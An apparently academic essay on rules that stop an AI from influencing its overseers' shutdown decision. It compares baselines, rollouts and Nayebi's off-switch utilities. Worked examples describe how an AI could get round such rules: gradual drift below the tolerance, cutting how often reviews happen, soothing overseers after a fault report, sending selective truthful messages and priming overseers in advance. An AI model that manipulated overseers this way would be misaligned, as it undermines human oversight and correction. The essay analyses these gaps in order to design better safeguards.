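Linear penalties resist drift because even the slightest influence on overseers lowers the AI's score. A rule with lexical priority has no such graded penalty, so an action either passes or fails.

With a tolerance of zero, an action passes only if it has no effect on p. The no-op always passes under the stepwise inaction baseline, because the evaluator would be comparing it with itself. Almost every other action fails, so the AI would do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues similarly objected that hard constraints on side effects could stop a robot from ever making an omelette.

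*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* discusses environments that are highly sensitive to "typical" actions, the ones an agent needs for a wide range of tasks. In these environments, a penalty either stops the agent from acting or has to be so weak that it allows harmful effects. The more precisely the agent can predict the consequences of its actions, the more strongly the penalty pushes it towards inaction. An AI with a good model of its overseers would find that nearly every choice of words in a status report changes p slightly. Nayebi's lexically ranked, per-step penalty can require exactly zero change because it applies to access to the off switch, which most work doesn't affect.

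A rule on p therefore needs a tolerance at least as large as the effect of ordinary work. In the drift case, an ordinary report lowers p by 0.01, and each push lowers it by no more than that. Under a rolling baseline, any tolerance below 0.01 prevents the AI from reporting, and any tolerance of 0.01 or more lets the whole drift through.

Small forecasting errors add up in the same way. If the AI's forecast understates every reduction in p by 0.005, the errors hide a fall of 0.10 over 20 steps. Naiff and Goel argue that a measure of impact needs to be accurate mainly for effects within the tolerance, and that overestimates are safer because they only restrict the agent more than necessary. Effects within the tolerance are also the ones that accumulate under a rolling baseline.

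### Changes that continue without the AI

So far p has changed only when the AI acted. Real overseers also change their minds between the AI's actions, and the AI can affect how they do so. To see what a rolling baseline leaves out in that case, let

- p(t) be the actual value of p after step t,
- q(t) be the initial inaction baseline at the same step,
- b(t) be the stepwise inaction baseline at the same step.

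The change in p during one step has two parts:

p(t) − p(t−1) = [p(t) − b(t)] + [b(t) − p(t−1)].

The first bracket is the stepwise deviation, the effect of the AI's latest action. The second is the change that would have occurred anyway, given everything the AI had done before. In the history where the AI never acts, the change during the same step is q(t) − q(t−1). Subtracting this from both sides and adding up all the steps gives

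p(T) − q(T) = sum of [p(t) − b(t)] + sum of {[b(t) − p(t−1)] − [q(t) − q(t−1)]}.

The starting values cancel because both histories begin at the same p. The left side is the AI's total effect, measured against the initial inaction baseline. The first sum on the right contains the stepwise deviations. The second contains the differences between how p changes by itself in the actual history and how it would have changed by itself if the AI had never acted. Comparing with the stepwise inaction baseline at each step leaves out the second sum.

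In the drift case, p doesn't change by itself in either history, so the second sum is zero. That sum matters when the AI changes something that keeps affecting the overseers. Suppose each step lasts a week and the overseers review the system's past work every week. In each review they find another old fault, which raises p by 0.01 whether or not the AI is doing anything new. If the AI never acts, p rises from 0.30 to 0.50 in 20 weeks.

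In week 1, the AI persuades the overseers to hold a review only every fourth week, starting in week 4. Nothing else it does affects p. The overseers hold 5 reviews instead of 20, and p ends at 0.35, which is 0.15 lower than it would have been.

| Baseline | Deviation over the 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| Initial inaction | Grows to 0.15 below |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.01 below in week 1, then zero |
| Previous-state | 0.01 above in each of the 5 review weeks, otherwise zero |
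| Starting-state | Grows to 0.05 above |

The stepwise inaction baseline counts the review that the AI cancelled in week 1. By week 2 the monthly schedule is already in place, so the other 14 reviews would be missing even if the AI did nothing from then on. Those reviews, worth 0.14, are all in the second sum. A linear penalty doesn't fix this, because the AI is penalized for 0.01 of influence but gets 0.15.

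The two baselines that use past values of p give an even more misleading result. They show the overseers becoming more inclined to order a shutdown, because p did rise, but by less than it otherwise would have. If the rule counts only reductions in p, the measured influence is zero under both.

An AI could therefore benefit from accepting one penalty for an action that lets it exert later influence without further penalties. Armstrong found a related incentive in his example, although it comes from the measure, not the baseline. If the robot can temporarily block itself from moving south, towards the red button, it will accept a one-off penalty to do so. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalties, because its moves no longer change its access to the red one. Armstrong argues that fixed baselines create this incentive too.

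The identity holds for a particular course of events only if chance events turn out the same way in both histories. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They want to compare the agent's conduct with what this person was actually going to do, rather than with an average of the two outcomes, but they don't know how to do that outside a simulation. Suppose a news story has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise p from 0.30 to 0.35. The average baseline is 0.305, so whenever the story appears, an AI that has done nothing would seem to have raised p by 0.045.

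### Inaction rollouts

Researchers can include delayed effects in the stepwise inaction baseline by comparing two inaction rollouts after each action. An inaction rollout is a forecast of what follows if the AI does nothing from a given state onward. One rollout starts from the state that the action produced, and the other starts from the state that a no-op would have produced. For example, if an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still intact one step later, so comparing the two states directly shows no breakage. The vase breaks in the first rollout but stays whole in the second.

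Rollouts also reveal the effect of the monthly reviews, provided they run for long enough.

| Rollouts end after | p with weekly reviews | p with monthly reviews | Deviation in week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Week 4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Week 8 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Week 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

When every rollout runs to the end of the episode, the second sum in the identity disappears. Let F(t) be the final value of p if the AI takes its first t actions and then does nothing. The deviation at step t is then F(t) − F(t−1). Over the episode, these deviations sum to F(T) − F(0), the difference between the actual final p and the initial inaction baseline. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the same effect when an agent builds another agent, with the rollouts in effect turning the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that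 starts at that moment.

But rollouts don't solve the drift case. Each of the 20 reports lowers the final p by 0.01, the same as its immediate effect, so all of them still pass with a tolerance of 0.02.

The method also relies on several assumptions, most obviously that the forecast covers the period in which the effect appears. Turner and colleagues compared their rollouts at a single later time step, the ninth in their experiments, and such a comparison misses any effect that appears later. Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise penalty instead uses a weighted average over all later steps, with weights that shrink by a discount factor at each step, so late effects count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lasting fall of 0.10 in p that begins 200 steps after the action counts as 0.10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.013, which would pass with a tolerance of 0.02.

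The forecast also needs a model of how the overseers would behave if the AI left them alone. In a comment on her 2020 forum post, Krakovna, writing as Vika, pointed out that this is less than a full model of the environment, because it only has to predict the results of no-ops. That is still difficult for overseers, because the model would have to predict how often they would hold reviews, what they would find and how much it would worry them.

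Finally, each rollout assumes that the AI never acts again. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing, because the forecast allows no action after the jump. An AI has the same difficulty if it tells its overseers about a fault and plans to explain it an hour later. The rollout leaves out the explanation, so the first message seems to raise p much more than it would in practice. *Challenges* suggests forecasting with a different policy, such as the agent's current one.

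### Effects that the AI has no reason to undo

Even accurate rollouts leave a gap, which Krakovna illustrated in 2020 with two examples. In the first, an agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road from A to B. It has to accelerate to start moving, but then the car keeps a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout shows the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent immediately receives a penalty, whether or not it later stops. By the time the car is near the crossing, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so carrying on adds no penalty. Stopping would differ from that default and would probably bring a second penalty. With the initial inaction baseline, the car would never have left A and the pedestrian would be unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

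In the second example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues turned this into a small decision problem in which wind blows through the open door and knocks over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, so they recommended that baseline. They based this conclusion on reasoning about the penalty, since their experiments compared rewards with and without an initial inaction baseline and did not include a stepwise version.

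A version for shutdown decisions might involve a monitoring dashboard. To install an upgrade, the AI has to take the dashboard offline. If it stays offline, the overseers will notice fewer faults, and p will end the episode 0.08 lower. If the AI turns it back on straight away, p will end where it would have been without the upgrade. An absolute linear penalty gives these totals, again before multiplication by β:

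| What the AI does after the upgrade | Stepwise inaction baseline with full rollouts | Initial inaction baseline, compared once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dashboard offline | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Turns it back on | 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 | 0 |

The stepwise baseline penalizes influence in both directions, so repairing the damage doubles the total penalty. A penalty on reductions alone would total 0.08 whether or not the AI turned the dashboard back on, so it would neither discourage nor encourage the repair.

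Under lexical priority, the result depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the AI can't take the dashboard offline, because the rollout assumes the AI will never turn it back on. This prevents the upgrade, even though the AI could have done it without any lasting effect. A tolerance of 0.10 allows the upgrade but also allows the AI to leave the dashboard offline afterwards. Since a fall of 0.08 in p is worth 0.48 points to the AI in the earlier example, it will do so unless the task itself rewards turning the dashboard back on.

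A tolerance can even prevent an AI from correcting a mistake. Suppose the AI mentions monthly reviews without expecting anyone to take up the idea, and the overseers adopt them in week 1. In week 2 the AI could suggest returning to weekly reviews. If the overseers agreed at once, they would hold 19 reviews by week 20 and p would end at 0.49. The stepwise inaction baseline is now the monthly schedule, under which p would end at 0.35. The suggestion therefore deviates from the baseline by 0.14, and a rule with a tolerance of 0.05 excludes it unless the rule counts only reductions in p.

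## Why does a fixed baseline reward offsetting, and what would that do to overseers?

A fixed baseline gives an AI a reason to undo its earlier influence, because every move back towards the starting point lowers the deviation. This helps when the AI has misled its overseers and can correct the mistake. But an AI that has told them something true and alarming has the same reason to calm them down. The examples below use the 20-step running case, in which p starts at 0.30 and stays there if the AI does nothing. The rule applies a linear absolute penalty after every step, and all totals are given before multiplying by β.

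### Reporting a fault

At step 5 the AI finds that it has been overwriting old backups and accurately reports this to its overseers, which raises p from 0.30 to 0.60. At step 6 the AI can carry on with its task or send a soothing message that brings p back to 0.30.

If the AI carries on, both fixed baselines give a deviation of 0.30 after each of the 16 steps from 5 to 20. If it soothes the overseers, the deviation is 0.30 after step 5 and zero after every later step. Under a rolling baseline, the report adds a deviation of 0.30 once, and soothing the overseers adds another 0.30.

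| What the AI does | Total with a fixed baseline | Total with a rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the fault | 0 | 0 |
| Reports it and leaves p at 0.60 | 4.80 | 0.30 |
| Reports it and soothes the overseers at step 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Under all four baselines, the AI gets the lowest penalty by staying silent, and it is an open question whether a truthful report should count as influence. Once the AI has made the report, though, soothing the overseers lowers its penalty by 4.50 under a fixed baseline and raises it by 0.30 under a rolling one.

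Tong and colleagues said they chose the stepwise inaction baseline because it avoids penalising one action several times and does not penalise inaction. The fixed baseline has neither property here. After the report, an AI that leaves its overseers alone still loses 0.30 at every step, and it can stop the losses only by changing their minds.

The saving also depends on timing. Soothing saves 0.30 for each remaining step, which comes to 4.50 at step 6 but only 0.30 at step 20. The AI therefore gains most by intervening right after the report, when the overseers are deciding what to do about it. In an episode of 1,000 steps, soothing at step 6 would save 298.50. If the rule compared p with the baseline only once, at the end, the saving would be 0.30 however long the episode lasted.

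The AI that expects 10 points for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down already gains 1.8 points by soothing, which lowers p by 0.30. Designers can outweigh that gain with a rolling baseline by setting β above 6. With a fixed baseline, however, raising β increases the gain from soothing, which is 1.8 + 4.50β points.

Under lexical priority, the AI can be forced to soothe its overseers. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would rule out the report in advance, but p could still reach 0.60 if the AI underestimated how much the news would alarm people. At step 6, the no-op and all ordinary work would then leave p 0.30 above the fixed baseline, so the AI would have to rule them out too. Only an action that lowered p to 0.35 or less in a single step would pass. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the AI could go back to work, and the rule would exclude any message that lowered p by more than 0.05.

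The AI can sometimes reassure overseers honestly. If it has restored the backups, the overseers should hear about it, and their concern should fall. But the fixed baseline lowers the AI's penalty by the same 4.50 whether it truthfully describes a repair or plays down the damage, because the penalty depends only on p.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online AI alignment encyclopaedia, describes an extreme form of this incentive. In its example, an AI must complete a task while keeping the world close to how it would have been if the AI had taken a "null action". The AI edits its programmers so that they act as they would have in that case.

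In another of the entry's examples, an AI sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. An AI could similarly prepare its overseers by persuading them at step 1 that fault reports are routine. Nobody has reported a fault yet, so p stays at 0.30 and the persuasion incurs no penalty under any baseline. If the report at step 5 then raises p only to 0.35, its total penalty falls from 4.80 to 0.80 with a fixed baseline and from 0.30 to 0.05 with a rolling one. Inaction rollouts would not reveal the preparation, because in them the AI never sends the later report.

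### An outside audit

Now suppose the AI reports nothing, but at step 10 an audit of the company's security raises p to 0.70. The AI did not cause the audit and could not have prevented it. At step 11 it can leave the overseers alone or use persuasion to bring p back down to 0.30.

| Baseline | Total if the AI leaves them alone | Total if it talks them down |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 4.40 | 0.40 |
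| Initial inaction | 0 | 4.00 |
| Previous-state | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.40 |

Only the starting-state baseline rewards an AI for talking the overseers out of shutting it down. This is interference, the same fault that made agents take the sushi off the belt. Under the initial inaction baseline, the baseline probability of shutdown rises to 0.70 with the audit, so an AI that talks the overseers out of it is penalized for a gap of 0.40 at each of the last ten steps. The total penalty is ten times the one under the stepwise inaction baseline, making the initial inaction baseline the strongest deterrent of the four in this case.

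Counting only reductions in p would remove the starting-state baseline's reward for interference, since a p of 0.70 is above the baseline and would carry no penalty. But the AI could then talk the overseers down from 0.70 to 0.30 without penalty, because p would not fall below its starting value.

The initial inaction baseline protects the audit only if the auditors would have reached the same findings without the AI. Suppose they examine code that the AI wrote and find it unsafe. If the AI had done nothing since the start, there would have been no code to examine, so the baseline value of p stays at 0.30. The overseers' alarm then counts as the AI's own influence, and reassuring them reduces the AI's penalty by 4.00. Audits of the AI's own work are also the most relevant to whether to shut it down.

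### Correcting a mistake

A fixed baseline does better when the AI has misinformed its overseers. At step 3, the AI wrongly tells them that its latest changes have passed every safety test, because it has misread an old log. They believe it, and p falls to 0.10. At step 8, the AI notices the error and can correct it, which would return p to 0.30.

With a fixed baseline, leaving the mistake uncorrected adds a penalty of 0.20 at each of 18 steps, for a total of 3.60. Correcting it at step 8 ends the penalty after five steps, for a total of 1.00, so the correction reduces the penalty by 2.60. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the AI receives a penalty of 0.20 for the reassurance and another 0.20 for the correction, because the overseers' false belief has become the reference point.

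The AI also loses 1.2 points of expected score by making itself more likely to be shut down. Under the fixed baseline, the reduction in penalty outweighs this loss once β is above about 0.46. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, raising β only increases the penalty for the correction.

But the fixed baseline rewards the AI for returning p to 0.30, and an honest correction may not return it there. Overseers who learn that the AI misread its own test results may trust it less than they did at the start.

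| What the AI does at step 8 | p afterwards | Total with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.10 | 3.60 |
| Gives a vague correction | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Gives a full account, which worries the overseers somewhat | 0.45 | 2.95 |
| Gives a full account, which worries them a lot | 0.55 | 4.25 |

The vague correction always incurs the smallest penalty. If a full account would raise p above 0.50, the AI would be penalized less for saying nothing than for giving that account, because the overseers' informed view would be further from the baseline than their mistaken one.

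### The dispute over desirable offsetting

Researchers on side effects have disagreed about whether a penalty should allow offsetting. Krakovna objected that the stepwise inaction baseline prevents useful offsetting as well as harmful offsetting. In her 2020 forum post as Vika, she proposed distinguishing the two by whether the effect the agent would undo is part of the task's objective.

In the front-door example, the agent should close the door behind it, because letting strangers in is not part of the errand. In Vase, taking the vase off the belt is the purpose of the task, so the agent should not put it back.

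Krakovna and colleagues make the same argument in an appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* and propose a remedy. Designers would use the initial inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and rely on a state-based task reward to discourage undesirable offsetting. As in the revised Vase example, the agent would earn reward for every step on which the task remains complete. They concede that a task reward can't list everything an agent should not do, but they think it reasonable to expect the reward to identify the effects that belong to the task, because these are part of what the agent should do.

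David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same distinction between desirable and undesirable offsetting but reject the remedy of rewarding states in which the task is complete. Such a state can still contain harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects. Many tasks have no completed state, because the agent collects reward as it goes along. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes also has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

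That last objection matters most for shutdown decisions. Suppose an AI finishes its task at step 8 and earns 1 point for each later step that the task remains complete, up to 12 points by step 20. Just before step 9, the overseers will decide whether to shut it down, which would end its reward. If the probability of shutdown is p = 0.30, the AI expects another 8.4 points, and lowering p to 0.10 would raise that to 10.8. If it had received its whole reward at step 8, it would have gained nothing by influencing the decision. Designers could keep awarding the points after a shutdown, but someone would have to keep checking whether the task was still complete.

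Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was unsolved and called for a new baseline. They suggested drawing a causal graph of the agent and its environment, with arrows from causes to effects. The baseline would stop the agent from interfering with anything the goal state causes, but let it undo other effects. This works only for tasks with a distinct goal state, and they left open how to extend it to other tasks.

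### Why the test transfers badly

Influence on a shutdown decision is never part of the task, since the rule is meant to keep the AI from pursuing it. Krakovna's test would therefore allow every kind of offsetting on p. It would rightly allow correcting the false reassurance, but it would also allow soothing the overseers after the fault report.

Soothing overseers differs from closing the front door because it doesn't restore the earlier state. Closing the door leaves the house as it was before, but an AI that soothes its overseers can't remove the report from their memory. It has to influence them again, so it has now influenced them twice on a decision that the rule is meant to leave to them.

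A commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether an impact measure should first judge whether the default outcome is good. She replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that its role is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. A fixed baseline for p can do this filtering, but when it rewards offsetting, it also gives the agent a reason to return p to its default, which goes beyond the role Krakovna intended. In the backup case, that default reflects what the overseers thought while they didn't know about the fault.

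In side-effect research, the deviation measure can make some distinctions that the baseline can't. Armstrong pointed out under the same post that killing a pedestrian is bad while making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects, and that the measure should penalise the pedestrian's death more heavily because it removes more options. But a rule on p measures only the distance between two probabilities, so it treats a rise of 0.30 after a truthful report the same as a rise of 0.30 after a false alarm.

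Overseers who see good work become more willing to leave an AI running. Their trust is an effect of the goal state, so it makes sense to protect it. If good work lowers p to 0.20, a fixed baseline penalises the AI by 0.10 per step, which rewards it for making a visible mistake that restores the overseers' earlier doubts. The causal version of the test would forbid this offsetting. Designers could also protect the overseers' alarm after a fault report by making fault reporting part of the task.

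But slanted reports are also part of doing the task, so the causal test would protect their effects too. Arbital illustrates this difficulty with the task of painting cars pink. The AI should let people notice that their cars are pink, so designers might exempt whatever follows from the finished paint job. That exemption would also cover the effects of paint made of self-replicating machines. The entry suggests that separating acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones may require value judgments, which low-impact rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

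The state-based task reward does not transfer easily either. To stop the AI from soothing its overseers after the fault report, the reward would have to exceed 0.30β for each step on which they remain alarmed, or 15 points per step when β = 50. If designers tied this reward to a high p, they would be rewarding the AI for frightening people. They could tie it to whether the overseers understand the fault correctly, but an evaluator who knew whether they did could tell them what they had misunderstood. Under lexical priority, the remedy is unavailable because no task reward can compensate for a deviation above the tolerance.

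### Net and gross influence

Fixed and rolling baselines treat offsetting differently because a penalty with a fixed baseline depends on net influence, while a linear penalty with a rolling baseline adds up gross influence. Net and gross influence were equal in the drift case, but they differ when the AI offsets its earlier influence.

| Case | Net influence | Gross influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fault report, left alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
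| Fault report, then soothing | 0 | 0.60 |
| False reassurance, left alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False reassurance, then correction | 0 | 0.40 |

Soothing and correction both reduce net influence to zero and double gross influence, so a penalty on a weighted sum, a × net + b × gross, cannot reward one and discourage the other, whatever the weights. Soothing changes the penalty by 0.30(b − a) and correction changes it by 0.20(b − a), and these always have the same sign.

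Distinguishing changes by direction seems more promising, since soothing lowers p and the correction raises it. A stepwise penalty on only reductions in p would be 0.30 for soothing the overseers and zero for the fault report or the correction, which is close to what designers want in these two cases.

This rule also fails in a slightly different version of the first case. Suppose the AI's report at step 5 is wrong and the backups are fine. The overseers believe the report, and p rises to 0.60. At step 6 the AI tells them about its mistake, which brings p back to 0.30.

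| | p after step 4 | p after step 5 | p after step 6 | What the overseers believe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report, then misleading reassurance | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A real fault is harmless |
| False alarm, then correction | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Correctly, that there is no fault |

The values of p are the same at every step in both cases. If the inaction forecasts are also the same, any rule that uses only p and its baseline must treat the two cases alike. It will either penalise an honest retraction or permit a misleading reassurance, whichever baseline, weight or direction its designers choose. Distinguishing the cases requires information about whether the AI's statements were true.

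Gross influence also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the AI puts the fault report and the soothing words in a single message, p can stay at 0.30 throughout because the two pushes cancel within the step. The deviation is then zero under all four baselines. An AI with a rolling baseline can therefore avoid a penalty for either push by mentioning the fault near the end of a cheerful progress report.

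### Comparisons over a long episode

The longer an episode lasts, the more depends on the overseers' initial beliefs, or on a forecast of what they would believe now without the AI. Naiff and Goel think an incentive for short-term offsetting may be desirable, but they worry more about reversing changes made long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. In the backup case, the AI still saves 1.80 by soothing its overseers at step 15. By then they may have delayed a release and hired a second reviewer because of the report. Designers could limit such reversals by resetting the baseline from time to time, but each reset would make the AI's past influence part of the new baseline.

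The starting-state baseline goes out of date. After a year, half of the overseers may have left, and an AI that restores p to 0.30 would be making their replacements agree with people who no longer work there.

The initial inaction baseline reflects both outside events and the imagined consequences of the AI's idleness. Suppose that, unlike in the running case, an idle AI would make p rise by 0.03 per step, from 0.30 to 0.90 by step 20, while an AI doing competent work keeps it at 0.30. The working AI ends 0.60 below the baseline, with penalties totaling 6.30, although its overseers are exactly as willing to shut it down as they were at the start. With a tolerance of 0.05, it breaks the rule at step 2. It could comply only by making the overseers as dissatisfied as an idle AI would have. The stepwise inaction baseline uses only one imagined idle step at a time, so each deviation is about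 0.03, which is within the tolerance.

In the imagined history, the overseers might also have shut the AI down at step 12. There would then be no later decision to forecast, so the designers would have to choose a value for the baseline themselves. If they set it to 1 because the overseers had decided on a shutdown, the real AI would receive a large penalty for every further step on which its overseers were content with it.

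Even inaction from the start may be a poor default. *Challenges* gives the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Similarly, if an AI takes over a half-finished server migration, the initial inaction baseline is the situation where the AI does nothing and its overseers have to deal with an outage.

Small differences between the two histories also grow. The AI's first message might determine which engineer reviews its work, and that engineer's habits might shape every later review. Lindner and colleagues point out that describing such a sensitive environment in less detail, as a rule on p does, only partly helps, because the small differences can still show up in the broader description.

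The forecast of p under inaction becomes less accurate as the histories separate. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the combined error after n steps has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √n.

| Steps since the start | Typical error in the initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.20 |

After 25 steps, the typical error is as large as the tolerance of 0.05. After 400 steps, an AI that had lowered p from 0.30 to 0.15 would still be within the range that inaction might have produced. Arbital describes the same loss of control for weather. If the AI will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does, it "might as well" rearrange it to suit itself. The stepwise inaction baseline restarts from the actual state at each step, so its error stays at 0.01 when it looks one step ahead, although longer rollouts would bring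 back some of the error growth.

Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing probabilities instead of single histories, and they credit the idea to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. An evaluator would average over all the outside events that might occur, once with the AI's actions and once with inaction, and compare the two averages. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of average in their example of the visitor and the vase.

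Averaging over whether the audit happens can hide a large effect on overseers. Suppose the audit has a 10% chance of happening, and the AI plans to persuade its overseers to return to p = 0.30 if it does. Without the AI, the average value of p after step 10 is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34. With the AI's plan, it is 0.30. The deviation of 0.04 is within a tolerance of 0.05, even though the AI lowers p by 0.40 whenever the audit happens.

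## What does a published shutdown rule with a per-step baseline guarantee?

Nayebi's published shutdown rule measures influence with a per-step baseline. Nayebi designed it for an assistant that must ask a human before it acts, and proved that the best strategy under the rule is to wait for approval, tell the truth and leave the off switch working. The proofs give much weaker protection to the human's decision to use the switch. The rule's bound on gradual loss of control is also too loose to exclude such a loss, even in a short run.

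### The off-switch game

The rule applies to a game about a single decision, in which the assistant and the human each see part of the situation. The assistant sends a message, which may be empty, and then disables the off switch and acts, switches itself off, or proposes an action and waits. If it waits, the human replies ON to let the action go ahead or OFF to shut the assistant down. Nayebi added the messages to an existing version of the game so that the rule could require honesty.

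Five utilities score each round, in order of priority:

| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the believed probability that the switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary rewards, as in attainable utility preservation |
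| U₅, task reward | Between −B and B |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five terms, and large gaps between the weights are meant to give the sum lexical priority. If B = 1 and any breach of U₄ loses the full point, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The lowest score for an assistant that waits is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, which it gets if it also lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. The highest score for one that disables the switch and acts is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher.

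### Access to the switch

Let s be the assistant's estimate of the probability that the switch works, meaning that an OFF reply really would shut it down. The second utility is then

U₂ = −|s before the action − s after it|.

An action that lowers s from 0.95 to 0.90 scores −0.05, and so does a repair that brings it back to 0.95.

In the July 2025 version, Nayebi calculates this by comparing the action with "symbolic inaction", an imaginary move that leaves the world exactly as it is. The belief after this move is the same as the belief before it, so the formula uses a previous-state baseline, although it refers to inaction. A real no-op would instead let the human and the rest of the world carry on for one step.

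This matters whenever something other than the assistant affects the switch. Suppose an electrician is about to repair a worn switch, which will raise s from 0.80 to 0.95. An assistant that doesn't interfere scores −0.15, but it could score 0 by talking the electrician out of the repair. If the forecast included the repair, not interfering would score 0 and preventing the repair would score −0.15.

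Nayebi changed the baseline in a revised version for a January 2026 workshop, which explicitly uses stepwise inaction. The new baseline's forecast includes the repair, so the electrician can work undisturbed. The baseline still updates at each step, because the forecast starts from the assistant's current belief about the world.

Suppose 20 actions each lower s by 0.01, taking it from 0.95 to 0.75. Because U₂ is linear, the penalties add up to 0.20. With a weight of 5, this subtracts only 1 point, while the task reward can differ by 2 points in a single round. The gaps between the weights produce a strict ranking only when every failure has a large enough minimum penalty, but the assistant can change s by arbitrarily small amounts.

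Nayebi's proof avoids this difficulty because it doesn't weigh U₂ against the task. Nayebi argues that U₁ already makes the assistant wait, and that waiting can't disable the switch, so U₂ is 0 whenever the assistant waits. The conditions on the weights require only that the weight of U₂ lies between those of U₁ and U₃. This argument doesn't cover what happens after the human replies ON. The human might approve a software update without knowing that it will break the stop command. Designers can include the switch among the auxiliary rewards in U₄, which would then penalise the update, but Nayebi leaves that optional.

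### A working switch and a free decision

U₂ concerns whether an OFF reply would work, whereas p is the probability that the overseers would give one. The switch can work perfectly even when p is zero. In one of Nayebi's examples, letting the assistant act is worth −2 and shutting it down is worth −1. The assistant waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone, but the human always replies ON, so the result is −2.

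Nayebi uses this example to show that an assistant can accept correction without benefiting anyone. To prove that people do benefit, he assumes that the human is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, meaning that the human shuts the assistant down whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. Nayebi wrote in slides for the 2026 workshop that the benefit depends on the human's policy, although the assistant's best policy does not. The result therefore assumes good judgement, which influence on overseers could damage.

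The main protection for that judgement is U₃, which penalises false statements, but Nayebi concedes in the appendix that a true message can leave out crucial information. In the last step of the proof, the assistant even chooses its message by its effect on the human's reply. It picks the truthful, lowest-impact message with the highest expected task reward, given the chances that the human will reply ON or OFF.

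The AI that expects 10 points for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down might have a choice between two true messages that score the same on U₄.

| Message | p | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 tests passed | 0.10 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| All 200 tests passed, but none covers the payment code | 0.40 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 |

The assistant sends the first message. If its task reward reflected the danger in the payment code, the choice could change. For example, if going ahead had an expected value of 0, the first message would be worth 0.4 and the second 1.6, so the assistant would send the second, which mentions the gap in the tests. The human therefore gets the relevant information when the task reward is right, but people need an off switch mostly for cases in which it is wrong.

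In the revised version, Nayebi assigns misleading truths to U₄, which he says blocks them when they lead towards irreversible outcomes. He also adds to U₄ an auxiliary reward that he describes as penalising any change the assistant causes in the probability that someone presses OFF within k steps, with k set to 1. Such a penalty would be very close to a rule on p with a stepwise inaction baseline.

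The formula instead takes the maximum of this probability over everything the environment, including the human, might do. Its value is 1 if the human can reach the switch and 0 if not. Locking the control room door would change it from 1 to 0, but reassuring the overseers until none of them wants to press the switch would leave it at 1, because they still could.

Designers could replace the maximum with a forecast of what the overseers would actually do, but small changes would then be hard to deter. U₄ is an average, so with ten auxiliary rewards, a fall of 0.01 in p would lower U₄ by only 0.001. To stop the assistant from accepting that loss in exchange for task reward when B = 1, the weight on U₄ would have to be over 2,000 times the weight on the task.

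The revised version offers two ways to handle very small penalties. The first rounds every impact up to a multiple of a fixed minimum, so that even the slightest impact counts. Applied to p, this would push the assistant towards silence, much as a tolerance of zero would. The second ignores impacts up to a fixed margin. With a rolling baseline, the assistant could use this tolerance again at every step.

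### The control meter

Nayebi extends the game to T rounds and adds a way to represent gradual loss of control. A control meter L runs from 0, full human control, to 1, none. After each action a, it changes to

L(t+1) = min{1, L(t) + η(a) + ξ(t)}.

The drift η(a) is the risk, between 0 and 1, that the designers assign to the action, and ξ(t) is random noise that averages zero. If every action had a drift of 0.02, L would rise on average from 0 to 0.40 in 20 rounds.

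Under condition C2, the assistant must never disable, hide or press the switch, and no move it makes may raise the expected value of L in the next round above what it would be after a no-op. The second requirement is a stepwise inaction baseline applied to control in general, and it limits only increases in L.

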